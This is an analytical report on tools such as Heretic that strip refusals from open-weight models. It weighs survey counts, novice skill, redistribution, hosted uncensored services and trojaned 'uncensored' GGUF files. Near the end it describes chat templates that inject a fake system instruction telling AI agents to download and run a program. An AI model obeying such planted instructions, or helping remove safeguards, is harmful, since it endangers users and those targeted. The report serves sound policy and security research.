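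Weidmann's argument is much stronger against a model that avoids politics, religion or sex than against one that refuses only to help with weapons, because the broader refusals interfere with a good deal of thought and the narrower ones with very little. But a tool that weakens refusals in general also weakens the narrow ones.

His argument about power also has a gap. Heretic gives the public an unrestricted version of an open-weight model, but the strongest models are not open-weight. WYSU cites an estimate from the *International AI Safety Report* that open models are less than a year behind, and notes that the difference may matter in cybersecurity. The powerful would keep their lead, though it would be smaller than if the public had only restricted models. Heretic also gives some power to people who would use it against others.

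Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, gives a reason to doubt the comparison with a search engine. He worries most that a chatbot may encourage someone. He describes altered models cheerfully praising a plan for a bomb, and imagines the effect on a person who has no other social contact. A search engine can return the same facts, but it does not praise the person searching. This is his impression from watching the models, and he does not say how often they respond this way.

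Hunter and Schwartz still see good uses for uncensored models. Schwartz mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research, and Hunter says that law enforcement might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. But according to the safety report, as quoted by WYSU, it can be difficult to distinguish legitimate uses from malicious ones once weights are public. A police force could also obtain an altered model privately, so its needs do not justify a public guide. An independent researcher's needs are a better justification, because the researcher may have no arrangement with a developer and no colleague to ask.

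### Could restrictions make people less safe?

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, defends openness with less reliance on individual liberty. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models may move the risk somewhere harder to see. He begins with access to hardware. He cites a count that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres where firms rent out computing power, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI uses. Organisations elsewhere mostly cannot train their own models, but they can download a small one and adapt it on an ordinary server.

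If governments restrict such models and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects people to get them through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. Activity that can now be partly audited would then move to places where almost nobody can audit it. He cites as evidence a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how many gave up instead. A restriction that deters most people might still reduce the total harm, even if it drives a few into hiding. Neither example involves people who wanted a model without refusals.

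Gomes also argues that restricting downloads doesn't address the underlying weakness. Researchers have undone a closed model's safety training through its provider's own fine-tuning service. But the provider can refuse a customer or close the loophole, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) use that difference to argue the opposite. A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot undo a mistaken release. They accept that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models has not yet occurred, but warn against treating this as proof of safety, because the models keep improving and the first clear evidence might be a disaster. They propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe. This would not affect models that are already public. It would also need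 agreement among countries, since a developer elsewhere could release what another had held back. Gomes points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a powerful open model in January 2025 despite American export controls on chips.

The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Gomes agrees that open weights let people remove safeguards, and he wants to combine openness with checks built into hardware, so that chips could verify and record what people run on them. His own argument points to a weakness in this plan. Removing refusals takes very little computing, so a check for large training runs would miss it, and the computers people already own don't have such checks. Hartford and Weidmann also seem unlikely to welcome a chip that reports on its owner.

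### Where the views part

Someone could consistently believe that Heretic lets a beginner alter a model, that the beginner cannot judge the result, that most users will download somebody else's version anyway, and that people should be free to publish the guides. Schwartz warns about how easy the work has become but approves of some of its uses. Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the skill, but they worry about the same motivated people as Schwartz does.

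The four views differ on four questions. The first is how far written guides and software can replace unwritten skill, both in altering a model and in preserving and checking it. The second is whether people still need the know-how when they can download a finished model. If hardly anyone does, the argument about skill concerns only the people who produce those models. The third is how much more someone can do with a model that no longer refuses than they could before. Hartford's comparison with a knife is reasonable if the answer is very little, but poor if a model can supply expertise that its user lacks. The fourth is whether moderation, law or the loss of a maintainer can stop the spread. Hartford thought that nothing could, while tiered release makes sense only if governments and developers can at least slow it for future models.

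## Can written guides and software replace unwritten skill?

If guides and software can replace unwritten skill, more people should be removing refusals than a few years ago, and more of them should be beginners. Their number is easier to check than their experience because anyone who publishes an altered model leaves a public record, though abandoned attempts usually go unrecorded. The fullest count of these records is a survey that 10a Labs published in September 2026, which allows a comparison of the months before and after Heretic's release.

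### Counting altered models

The data cover Hugging Face and GitHub from January 2024 to early March 2026. On Hugging Face, 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models, whose safety behaviour somebody had intentionally changed. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of uncensored models with others, and 178 datasets. The originals matter most here because a redistributor can compress a model without knowing how to change its safety behaviour. On GitHub, 10a Labs started with 44,705 projects and kept 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. These applications are evidence of how people use the models but don't show who can make them.

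OpenAI's GPT-5 model sorted the candidates in a single pass, and nobody compared its decisions with a person's. 10a Labs did not measure how many altered models GPT-5 missed or how many ordinary ones it let in. A constant error rate would have little effect on comparisons between months, but the rate may have changed. A model is easy to recognise as altered if its page names Heretic, but people who used other methods may not have mentioned them. Some of the growth could therefore come from clearer labels.

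The survey also counts repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) rather than distinct sets of weights. A producer who uploads two slightly different attempts at the same model counts twice. The survey omits private collections and Chinese hosting sites.

### Before and after Heretic

Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers who had ever published an original rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

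The number of models made with Heretic jumped from zero in October 2025 to 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. About 106 of November's originals therefore came from other methods. In the first quarter of 2026, Heretic's share was 54%.

| Period | Originals a month | Made with Heretic | Other or unknown means |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to October 2025 | about 89 | 0 | about 89 |
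| November 2025 | about 238 | 132 | about 106 |
| November 2025 to early March 2026 | about 338 | about 183 | about 155 |

The last row assumes that Heretic's share was 54% throughout. If so, about 155 originals a month were made with other methods, up from 89. Heretic would account for 183 of the total rise of 249 a month, or nearly three quarters, and other methods for 66.

This is good evidence that Heretic had a large effect. If existing producers had merely switched to it, the output of other methods should have fallen as Heretic's grew, but according to the labels it rose. Because it rose, something else also seems to have been pushing production up at the same time, so Heretic shouldn't be credited with all of the growth.

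The calculation depends on the share from a single quarter, which is incomplete because the 2026 data cover only about 2.3 months. November's share was almost the same, which is reassuring, but 10a Labs gives none for December. Production also seems to have kept rising. If November's total was about 238, the remaining months averaged about 367, and other methods would have produced nearly 170 a month.

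The missing labels are a bigger worry. Of all the originals in the survey, 21% had no sign of how they were made, and another 17% were labelled as abliterated but without a particular tool. If the same 38% lacked a tool label after November, about 128 of the 155 could have come from Heretic, leaving only 27 that definitely did not. Heretic's share could then be anywhere from 54% to about 92%. At the top of that range, use of the other methods would have collapsed, and Heretic would account for more than the whole rise. That is unlikely, because every model without a tool label would have to be Heretic's, but the survey cannot rule it out.

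The figure of 89 may mislead in the other direction, because it is an average over almost two years. If production was already climbing, it would have passed 89 by the autumn of 2025 without Heretic. There are signs that it was. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of altered models and appeared on 18 October 2025, the month before Heretic's release. The non-exhaustive search of February 2024 had returned 267 results for "uncensored". The two searches differed too much to give a rate of growth, but production was almost certainly rising.

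There were also more models to alter. Chinese developers' models rose from 1% of the new repositories in the survey in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of one family of models from Alibaba. 10a Labs thinks producers chose that family because it was widely used, not because it was Chinese. A producer who alters each new model will publish more when developers release more, even if the producer's skill hasn't changed.

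Publicity about Heretic may also have contributed to the growth in other methods. A person who read about it might have become interested in the subject and then used a different method. In that case, Heretic would have caused part of that growth, but not by making the work easier.

### Other counts

NCITE is the counterterrorism consortium that demonstrated altered models to members of Congress. On 3 September, it said that no abliterated model existed in 2023 and that more than 5,000 exist now (NCITE, 2026). But at the end of May, WYSU had reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. If the number is rising steadily, as NCITE says, the later count should not be lower. NCITE and WYSU may have used different searches, or one of the figures may have been old.

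It is unclear whether either count includes compressed copies. Both probably do, since 10a Labs found only 3,471 originals by all methods up to early March. If so, the jump from 600 to 6,000 overstates how many more models people were altering, because each altered model can have several copies.

The count of zero for 2023 is plausible for abliteration, which rests on a finding published in June 2024, but Eric Hartford and others were removing refusals by fine-tuning before then. Unlike fine-tuning, abliteration needs no further training. According to NCITE research cited by WYSU, abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways on Hugging Face. The counts therefore reflect a change of method as well as an increase, and Heretic automates the newer method.

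Heretic's developer put the number of models at more than 3,500 by late May, according to the Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of the Financial Times report. The survey's numbers imply only about 820 up to early March. Both figures could be right if he included copies or if production rose very steeply in the spring. He had an obvious interest in a high number, but so far nobody has published an independent count for those months.

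### The people behind the models

The number of altered models can grow without more people learning to make them, because a program that does the work lets one person alter many models. 10a Labs describes a producer who used Heretic on models from 72 different families in 79 days, and so made at least 72 of the roughly 820 models. Heretic users published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 3.5 for people who edited weights with an earlier research library and 2.1 for those who fine-tuned on examples with the refusals taken out.

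Heretic users were also less likely to publish once and stop: 48.7% did so, compared with 69–75% for fine-tuning methods, as one would expect if the program had removed the tedious part of the work. The true difference may be greater, because someone who first used Heretic in February had only a few weeks to publish again before the data ended, while people who fine-tuned models in 2024 had well over a year.

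Still, the first people to take up a new program are often enthusiasts who would have carried on anyway, and some may have altered models for years by other methods. People who stop after one model have not always failed, since they may have wanted only one, for example to write horror stories.

The rise in the number of producers is better evidence that new people could do the work. About 29 new producers appeared each month before Heretic, and about 92 afterwards. 10a Labs credits Heretic with this expansion, but its own averages suggest a smaller role. If Heretic users made about 820 models with it, at an average of 4.6 each, there were about 180 Heretic users. Even if all of them were new, about 235 of the 415 new producers used something else or did not name their method.

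About 180 people is a small group compared with the millions who heard of Heretic from PewDiePie. The count excludes people who used the program and kept the result on their own computers, and there may be many of them. It also excludes people who installed it, hit an error and gave up. Without both groups, the survey can't be used to calculate a success rate. It shows that more people succeeded, but not that a typical person would.

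### Instructions and decisions

A guide and a program can contain the same method but require very different things of the user. A guide describes choices that the reader has to make. For example, it may say to change the weights enough to stop the refusals but no more. The author knows from experience what that looks like and may give a setting that worked on one model. A reader with another model has to decide whether the same setting is right and notice when it is not.

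Heretic chooses the settings itself, so the user need not know that there is a choice to make. It scores each alteration by how often the model still refuses and how far its behaviour has moved from the original. A person working by hand would do something similar, changing a setting, looking at the result and trying again, but the program does it faster.

The software still depends on its developer's judgement about what it should measure. It can protect only the abilities it measures, so a model might score well and still have become worse at long conversations or at a language nobody tested. An experienced producer might notice this in an afternoon's use, but a beginner who trusts the score might never find out. Checking for such losses matters more as models grow, because directly editing the very largest ones is less certain to work and can leave them noticeably worse.

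Even people who publish altered models often remove the safeguards only in part. Sokhansanj tested 20 representative altered models on unsafe requests, and 10a Labs reports that they complied with 74.1% on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. The altered models still failed to comply with about a quarter of the requests, so publishing an uncensored model is weak evidence that someone has mastered the skill. All 20 predate the program Heretic, so these results don't measure how well it works.

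The closest thing to a public test of Heretic is the Financial Times' trial with Alice. The Irish Times reports that altering a Meta model in that trial took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware. Heretic's developer said he had removed the safeguards from a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release, but he knew the program better than anyone and could have repaired it if it had failed on the new model.

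A dataset, like software, can spare people from making decisions themselves. To fine-tune a model so that it stops refusing, someone has to choose the examples and remove anything that would teach it to refuse. Once that person publishes the dataset, others can reuse it without repeating the work or thinking much about it. Lin and colleagues already knew of 89 such datasets when they began their search for uncensored models, a few months before Heretic existed. Anyone who trained a model on one of these relied on someone else's judgement, much as a Heretic user does.

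### Was it expert work before Heretic?

According to 10a Labs, removing refusals before November 2025 required working knowledge of a model's internals. A producer had to either load the weights, find the pattern associated with refusals and change it with their own code, or fine-tune the model on suitable examples. If that is right, Heretic turned a specialist's job into one that almost anybody could do, as Alice's chief executive said.

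Even before Heretic, newcomers didn't have to discover how refusals work inside a model, because somebody else had done so and written the code. By 2024, an interested reader could find a public tutorial that explained abliteration and included a notebook with working code. Lin and colleagues cite one such tutorial in their August 2025 paper, and the public scripts and criminal-forum coaching they describe also came before Heretic.

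Fine-tuning fits the claim even less well, because it requires little understanding of how the model works inside. A person can fine-tune a model with a borrowed dataset and script without knowing where in the model a refusal comes from. They do need to know how to run training software and what to do when it fails, but that skill is common among programmers, and people learn it for purposes unrelated to refusals.

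However, the existence of a public notebook doesn't prove that beginners could use it. A model other than the author's may have differently named parts or need more memory, and the reader then has to understand the code well enough to change it. Lin and colleagues found people sharing scripts, but they may have been teaching others who already knew how to program. The laser builders in Collins's study also had detailed documents, yet those who succeeded still needed a visit or a telephone call.

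The survey's claim is probably wrong about repeating a published example and closer to the truth about adapting one. Before Heretic, a patient reader with some programming experience could copy a published example, but understanding the code helped a good deal when altering a model the tutorial did not cover. Heretic covered many models from the start and chose the settings for each. Its main contribution may have been to remove the need to adapt anything, at least as long as somebody keeps it working with new models.

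The figures for producers are consistent with this reading but don't prove it. Roughly 640 people or groups had published an original before Heretic, and most of those who used fine-tuning published only one. They could have been experts with little interest in the subject, or equally people who followed a tutorial once, on the model it was written for, and found the next model too much trouble.

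### People who get stuck

The discussion pages on Hugging Face give some idea of where ordinary users get stuck. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,250 threads about 38 popular models, removed those that were very short or contained only images, and randomly sampled 662 of the rest. Two researchers labelled the threads by subject and agreed closely when working independently.

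Forty-nine threads were about fine-tuning, and in about a fifth of these, someone asked for help with the process itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning remains technically difficult for many developers, even with methods that need less computing power. But a fifth of 49 is only about ten threads, so the true proportion could easily be as low as an eighth or as high as a third.

The individual cases are more informative than the percentage. Having several online tutorials made it harder for one user to fine-tune a Meta model, because they gave conflicting instructions for formatting the training examples. Each tutorial may have worked for its author, but a reader who combined advice from several could fail without misreading any of them. To choose between them, the reader would need to know why the formats differed.

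Another user trained a model to write captions in Chinese. The training changed the language but ruined the captions, whose accuracy was zero. Someone removing refusals could likewise end up with a model that answers everything but gets it wrong. This user at least knew the training had failed, because a caption is easy to compare with a picture.

Getting a model to run caused more discussion than fine-tuning did, with 121 threads about running models from code or setting them up on a computer or server. In one, a user followed the recommended method and failed because the standard software did not yet support the new model. A program for removing refusals will have the same problem if it depends on software that does not yet support the model.

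Users also had trouble testing models. Of 12 threads about benchmarks, around half came from people who could not reproduce a published score, often when using the officially recommended settings. Users who cannot confirm the abilities of an unaltered model will find it hard to tell how much an alteration has weakened it, because a lower score may come from the change to the weights or from a mistake in the test.

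The most common complaint, found in 85 threads, came from people asking for permission to download a model, because some developers require users to apply first. This barrier is unrelated to skill, and it is likely to stop fewer people who want an uncensored model, since an approved producer can publish an altered version for everyone else.

This evidence concerns ordinary use. Only two of the 662 threads were about content moderation, and the sample left out models with fewer than 50 discussion threads, so it probably contains little from people who work on uncensored models. It also can't show how often people fail, because those who follow a guide successfully have little reason to start a thread, and those who are completely lost may not know what to ask. But fine-tuning is one of the two main ways to remove refusals, and someone who cannot format training examples will have the same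 trouble when the purpose is harmful.

The fine-tuning threads and the survey are consistent, because Heretic uses a different method. It edits weights directly, so its users don't need training examples and can't make mistakes formatting them. They still have to get a model running, which came up in more threads than fine-tuning did. It seems that fine-tuning still gives many people trouble, but a growing number of producers no longer need to try it.

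### A trial with novices

None of these sources has data on a group of beginners who all attempted the same task, including those who failed. An evaluation institute could collect this data in a controlled trial by recruiting people who had never altered a model, giving only some of them a guide, and comparing how many in each group succeeded.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience carry out laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and staff gave them goals but no instructions for reaching them. The results concern manual skills, such as keeping a sample clean, so they are not evidence about software, but the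 same design would work well for studying it.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the trial began, so they could not choose a more flattering one afterwards. Coordinators mixed the samples from both groups so that the assessors would not know who had used AI. A trial on refusals could do the same by removing the names from the altered models and testing them together.

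Only 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the other group completed the main sequence of tasks, so the trial provided little evidence about the difference. But the biologists also recorded how far each person got, and the group with AI had more people reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A similar trial on removing refusals could record whether each person got the original model to run, produced an altered one, lowered its refusals, and kept its other abilities. This would distinguish beginners who cannot install the software from those who alter the model but damage its other abilities.

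Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, after consulting experts and running a pilot. They were far too optimistic about the whole sequence, but too pessimistic about growing cells, which more than half of the group without AI managed. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. If biologists could misjudge which parts of their own work depended on unwritten skill, AI specialists may do so too. That is a reason to distrust confident claims on either side about what a novice can do with Heretic.

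A trial on refusals would cost much less per participant, since the work might take a day or two instead of eight weeks, so it could include more people. The number needed depends on the size of the difference. If 30% of people succeeded with a guide and 60% with software, about 42 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference by the usual standards. If the rates were 20% and 30%, each group would need about 290.

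At least three groups would be useful in a trial: one with general information about running models, one with a written guide to removing refusals, and one with software that does it automatically. In some versions of the trial, participants should also be able to ask questions on a forum. Hong and colleagues let people read forums but not post on them, and blocked chat and email. That suited a study of people working alone, but here it would leave out one of the main ways people learn to alter models.

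The participants should judge their own results before the assessors do, but self-reports alone would be unreliable. In the biology trial, people with AI thought it helped them less as the weeks passed, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Comparing a participant's opinion of an altered model with its measured performance would show whether beginners can tell a good model from a damaged one. Neither the survey nor the discussion threads can show this.

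An institute could avoid creating anything dangerous by training a model to refuse a harmless subject, such as cookery, and asking participants to remove that refusal. The test would be imperfect, because real safeguards may be more deeply trained and harder to remove. But it would let the institute recruit members of the public and publish the success rates without publishing instructions. An institute is a better choice to run the test than a security company, which has something to sell, or the software's developer.

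A study would have to repeat the trial, ideally with a model released after the software's last update. Readers of a guide would then have to adapt it, and users of the software would find out whether it still worked. If the software failed and its users didn't know why, they would be no more able to alter a new model than before they heard of the software.

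## Do people still need the know-how when finished models can be downloaded?

People who can't get Heretic to work, or have never heard of it, can download a model that someone else has altered. A producer has weakened its refusals, a redistributor may have compressed it to fit on an ordinary computer, and an application builder may have added a chat window. All three need some skill, but only the producer needs to know anything about removing refusals.

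### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers on Hugging Face, 61% of whom had published only one original model. The 22 most prolific made 31% of the 3,471 originals, an average of nearly 50 each.

At least 1,011 redistributors turned these originals into 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. Other people made about 1,800 of these copies from one producer's 192 models, more than nine per model and over a fifth of the total. The remaining originals had about two copies each.

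Redistribution is much more concentrated than production. Three redistributors made 52% of the copies, and the largest made 36%. The largest describes itself as a team, has automated much of the work, and takes requests in public, with roughly 3,000 discussions so far. Another of the three has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and uncensored ones are an incidental part of that work. Redistributors need to understand file formats and have plenty of computing power and storage, but they would need the same things to compress a model with its safeguards intact.

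Only 24% of the producers also redistribute models, which comes to about 250 people or groups. This suggests that different people can easily do the two jobs. The other producers may be able to compress a model but not bother because somebody else will do it. 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate, and they hardly need to, since a redistributor can take any public model without asking.

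Someone who downloads a compressed copy of a model with its safeguards removed seems to get about the same lack of refusals as with the larger version. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to compressed copies and to the models they came from. The copies answered 68% of the requests and the larger versions 72%. The test covered only 12 copies and did not measure their other abilities.

So a few skilled people can supply many unskilled ones, but those few are replaceable. Without the 22 most prolific producers, 69% of the originals would still have appeared, and some redistributor would probably have compressed the popular ones. The survey doesn't compare the quality of the models, so it is unclear how much users would have lost.

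### Applications

The builders of the 1,643 applications in 10a Labs' survey need to know how to program, but they can use the model as it comes. Many get it through Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs open-weight models with very little setup. The descriptions of 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

10a Labs concludes that ease of access matters more to builders than the number of models available. One family of altered models is used in 499 applications, or 30%, and 10a Labs thinks the main reason is that Ollama's own catalogue includes it. Only 109 applications use models from the producer whose 192 models attracted so many copies, although some of those applications are among the most popular. The conclusion is plausible, but the leading family's creator had also published an unusually large number of models, and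 a well-known name may have attracted builders too.

Even an application meant for crime may require no further work on the model. 10a Labs describes one person who published two hacking tools that ran on the same downloaded model. What made them hacking tools was the instructions given to the model and the software connected to it. The builder had to know programming and perhaps hacking, but not how to remove a model's refusals.

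Users of the applications need even less skill, though a beginner may still be unable to install one from GitHub. More than a third of the applications are general chatbots, which people can use just by typing once the software is running.

### Growth before Heretic

People published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before Heretic came out in November, so Heretic cannot have started it.

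By Lin and colleagues' broad definition, people published 872 uncensored models in March 2025, up from 42 in April 2023. Something other than a shortage of altered models had therefore probably been holding applications back.

10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, which it says had matured as a way of distributing models at about that time. The evidence is fairly weak. 10a Labs doesn't date or measure Ollama's maturing, so nobody can check how closely the two trends match. It also doesn't report whether the share of applications mentioning Ollama was rising. If easy installation caused the growth, that share should have been higher among applications published after mid-2025 than among earlier ones.

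Small open-weight models were also getting better, and coding assistants were making it quicker to write any application. The most useful comparison would be with applications built on ordinary open models, which the survey doesn't cover. If those multiplied just as fast, then people were writing more AI applications in general, and some happened to choose an uncensored model. A smaller problem is that an application's creation date may be earlier than the date it began using an uncensored model.

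The timing also doesn't show that Heretic was unimportant to applications. Builders will want altered versions of new models, and Heretic makes those quicker to produce. The survey ends about four months after Heretic's release, so it could miss any delayed effect.

### What people use them for

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, which it defined as designed for hacking, fraud, making malware, or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as "ambiguous". It had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises documents counted as ambiguous if it used an uncensored model.

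The last part of the definition is broad. The survey found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all 266 were malicious, at least 145 of the malicious applications must be something else, such as chatbots or erotic role-play. Some of the cybersecurity tools may belong to people who test their own defences.

Lin and colleagues got a much lower figure from a smaller collection. Two security professionals spent seven days reading GitHub projects and agreed on 229 that used uncensored models. They judged most of these benign and 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling rather than hacking. The two studies searched differently, and criminal use may have grown between them, since Lin and colleagues' model data end in July 2025. But the gap between 6% and 25% is large enough that much of it could come from different definitions, so neither figure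 should be quoted without its definition.

Both figures count published projects, including ones that nobody uses. GitHub users can star a project to show that they like it, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each.

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys came closer to measuring actual use by spending 293 days examining computers that ran models through Ollama and that anyone could reach over the internet, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Among thousands of installations, they found hundreds where someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. They could read the model's standing instructions in about a quarter of the cases, and judged that 7.5% of these could enable harm. That percentage includes models with their safeguards intact.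 The study also missed computers that were closed to outsiders, as a careful criminal's would be.

### The count of 11,598

Lin and colleagues' count of uncensored models is more than three times 10a Labs' count of originals, even though it ends eight months earlier. This is partly because Lin and colleagues' count includes copies and partly because the definitions of "uncensored" differ.

Lin and colleagues traced the ancestry of models with a graph that linked each model or dataset to whatever it had come from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as having safeguards, relying mostly on claims on the models' own pages, and did the same for 171 datasets. They then trained a neural network to label the rest from their descriptions and their neighbours in the graph.

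The network correctly classified 98.9% of the labelled models held back from training, but this mainly shows that its classifications matched the model pages. It misclassified one model with safety training as uncensored because the model's page warned that the output might be unpredictable. The researchers also tested some models directly. They chose 12 made by each of four methods and added the models these came from, for a total of 84. All 84 were uncensored, but because the researchers picked equal numbers from groups of very different sizes, this does not guarantee that all 11,598 models are.

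| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models published | January 2024 to early March 2026 | March 2022 to July 2025 |
| Meaning of "uncensored" | Someone intentionally changed the safety behaviour | The model lacks proper safeguards, for whatever reason |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 8,647 |
| Blends with other models | 547 | 744 |
| Trained, fine-tuned or directly edited | 3,471 | up to 2,168 |

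Three quarters of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues counted are copies. Without them, about 2,950 remain, fewer than the 3,471 originals in the later survey. Quoting 11,598 as the number of times people have removed a model's safeguards therefore overstates that number by a factor of at least 3.9.

The broader definition also includes base models that never had refusal training. Some of these general-purpose models are among the earliest in the count, which appeared in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Lin and colleagues don't say how many such models they counted. Subtracting them all would be hard because the count also includes their copies and fine-tuned versions.

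These models affect the download figures even more. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total. Seven of the ten most downloaded are general-purpose models in the form their developers released, and they account for about 73 million downloads, or 40%. Only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. The totals are therefore a poor measure of demand for models whose refusals somebody has removed.

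A model that never learnt to refuse is still useful to a criminal. One of the earliest models in the count reportedly powered chatbots that people later advertised on underground forums as having no limits. The chatbots' builders had no safeguards to remove. Such models are weaker than current ones, so criminals have a reason to want altered versions of newer models.

### What criminals teach each other

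Lin and colleagues narrowed a collection of 16,106 posts down to 32 criminal-forum listings. Twenty advertised finished applications. In the other 12, experienced users coached newcomers and recommended 60 uncensored models.

The posts mostly taught readers which model to download and how to build an application around it. This supports the view that finished models matter more than guides, because even people who wrote detailed instructions for criminals didn't expect their readers to alter a model. But the researchers found the posts by searching for the names of uncensored models they already knew. A post explaining how to remove the refusals from an ordinary model might not contain any of those names, so the search could have missed it.

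### Hosted services

Customers of a hosted service don't even have to download a model. The company runs an altered model on its own computers, and customers use it through a web page or an API, which lets one program use another. They also don't need powerful hardware, because a model too large for a laptop can run in a data centre.

Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that used uncensored models. Thirty-seven offered erotic role-play, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered both. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It had renamed its altered models, so customers could use one without knowing where it came from. About 71% of the services also offered ordinary models, which suggests that many customers were paying for a convenient product and not only for the lack of refusals.

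Some companies openly sell access to altered models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes one that offers altered open-weight models for offensive security work and for testing other AI systems. The company's co-founder says that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". Customers can add their own limits through a moderation layer, but the company has no robust check on who they are. Some security firms find such models valuable. Others would rather fine-tune an existing model themselves to suit their own work, so they still have a use for the know-how.

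Hosted services can also depend on hobbyists. 10a Labs describes a company that paid a well-known producer to make an altered model. The company published the model, and the usual redistributors and others made 73 copies. The company also sells access to uncensored models, including one made with Heretic, from $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Its customers are paying to use the result of somebody else's skill, although anyone with a suitable computer can run the commissioned model for free.

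Criminals sell subscriptions as well. TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware* reports on two chatbots studied by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One cost $50 a month or $220 for life, and the other was free. Each apparently had hundreds of subscribers on Telegram, far fewer than the role-play service's 14,000 users. The evidence doesn't establish the headline's claim about unskilled hackers, because Unit 42's own researchers were the ones who got working malware from the paid chatbot.

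The company behind a hosted service can read requests, keep records, block customers or close down, just as the provider of a model with safeguards can. Running the model at home avoids all this, so anyone with something to hide has a reason to learn how, even when a website would be easier.

### Malware in "uncensored" downloads

Running a model downloaded from a stranger can expose the user to malware. On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face for hidden malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five were malicious, and that all five claimed to be uncensored models.

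GGUF is the file format that most people use to run models at home. Besides the weights, a GGUF file usually contains a chat template, a small program that prepares the conversation before the model reads it. The template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. In three of the models, a common phrase in the user's message made the template add a fake system instruction for any AI agent with access to the computer's command line to download and run a program. Nobody knows what that program did, because Düzgün could not get a copy.

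The other two models had a Windows spying program hidden at the end of the file, in a part that software for running models never reads, and they worked normally. Days after uploading them, the attacker changed the templates so that the model began each answer with a command for the user to run, which would release the hidden program. According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, a German analysis of the case (Cornelißen, 2026), the program could steal saved passwords, record typing and watch through the webcam.

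The title of Düzgün's report exaggerates. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November, but Düzgün himself points out that one person can download a file repeatedly. Loading the two spying models was not enough to infect a computer, because the user also had to run the line. Cornelißen notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected. Five is also very few compared with the thousands of uncensored models on the site, although a scan may miss tricks it wasn't designed to find.

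By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five. Cornelißen found that one of the files was still available through Ollama's catalogue, where it had 173 downloads.

Attackers probably chose the word "uncensored" because it attracts people who expect to get a model from a stranger. Ordinary models are available from their developers' official pages, but the developers don't offer versions without refusals. Someone who wants one usually has to trust whoever altered the model, and often a redistributor too.

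### Choosing whom to trust

Download counts and likes are a poor guide to whether a model is genuine. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model became the top trending project on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attackers are suspected of inflating those numbers. The same attackers seem to have been behind six other projects, including one labelled uncensored.

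GitHub stars are no more reliable. In late November, criminals advertising fake cheats for a children's game gave one another's projects some 340,000 stars, or about 200 per project, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. That campaign didn't involve uncensored models, but the applications in 10a Labs' survey average seven stars, so a fake one with 200 would look more popular than nearly all the real ones.

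Some of the skill of choosing a model is easy to write down. Cornelißen advises readers to check how long an account has been active and whether it explains how it made the file, and to ignore download counts and likes. A beginner could follow this advice immediately, and it would have helped with the two spying models. The account that uploaded them was new and had already created 12 empty pages named after models that people expected to be released.

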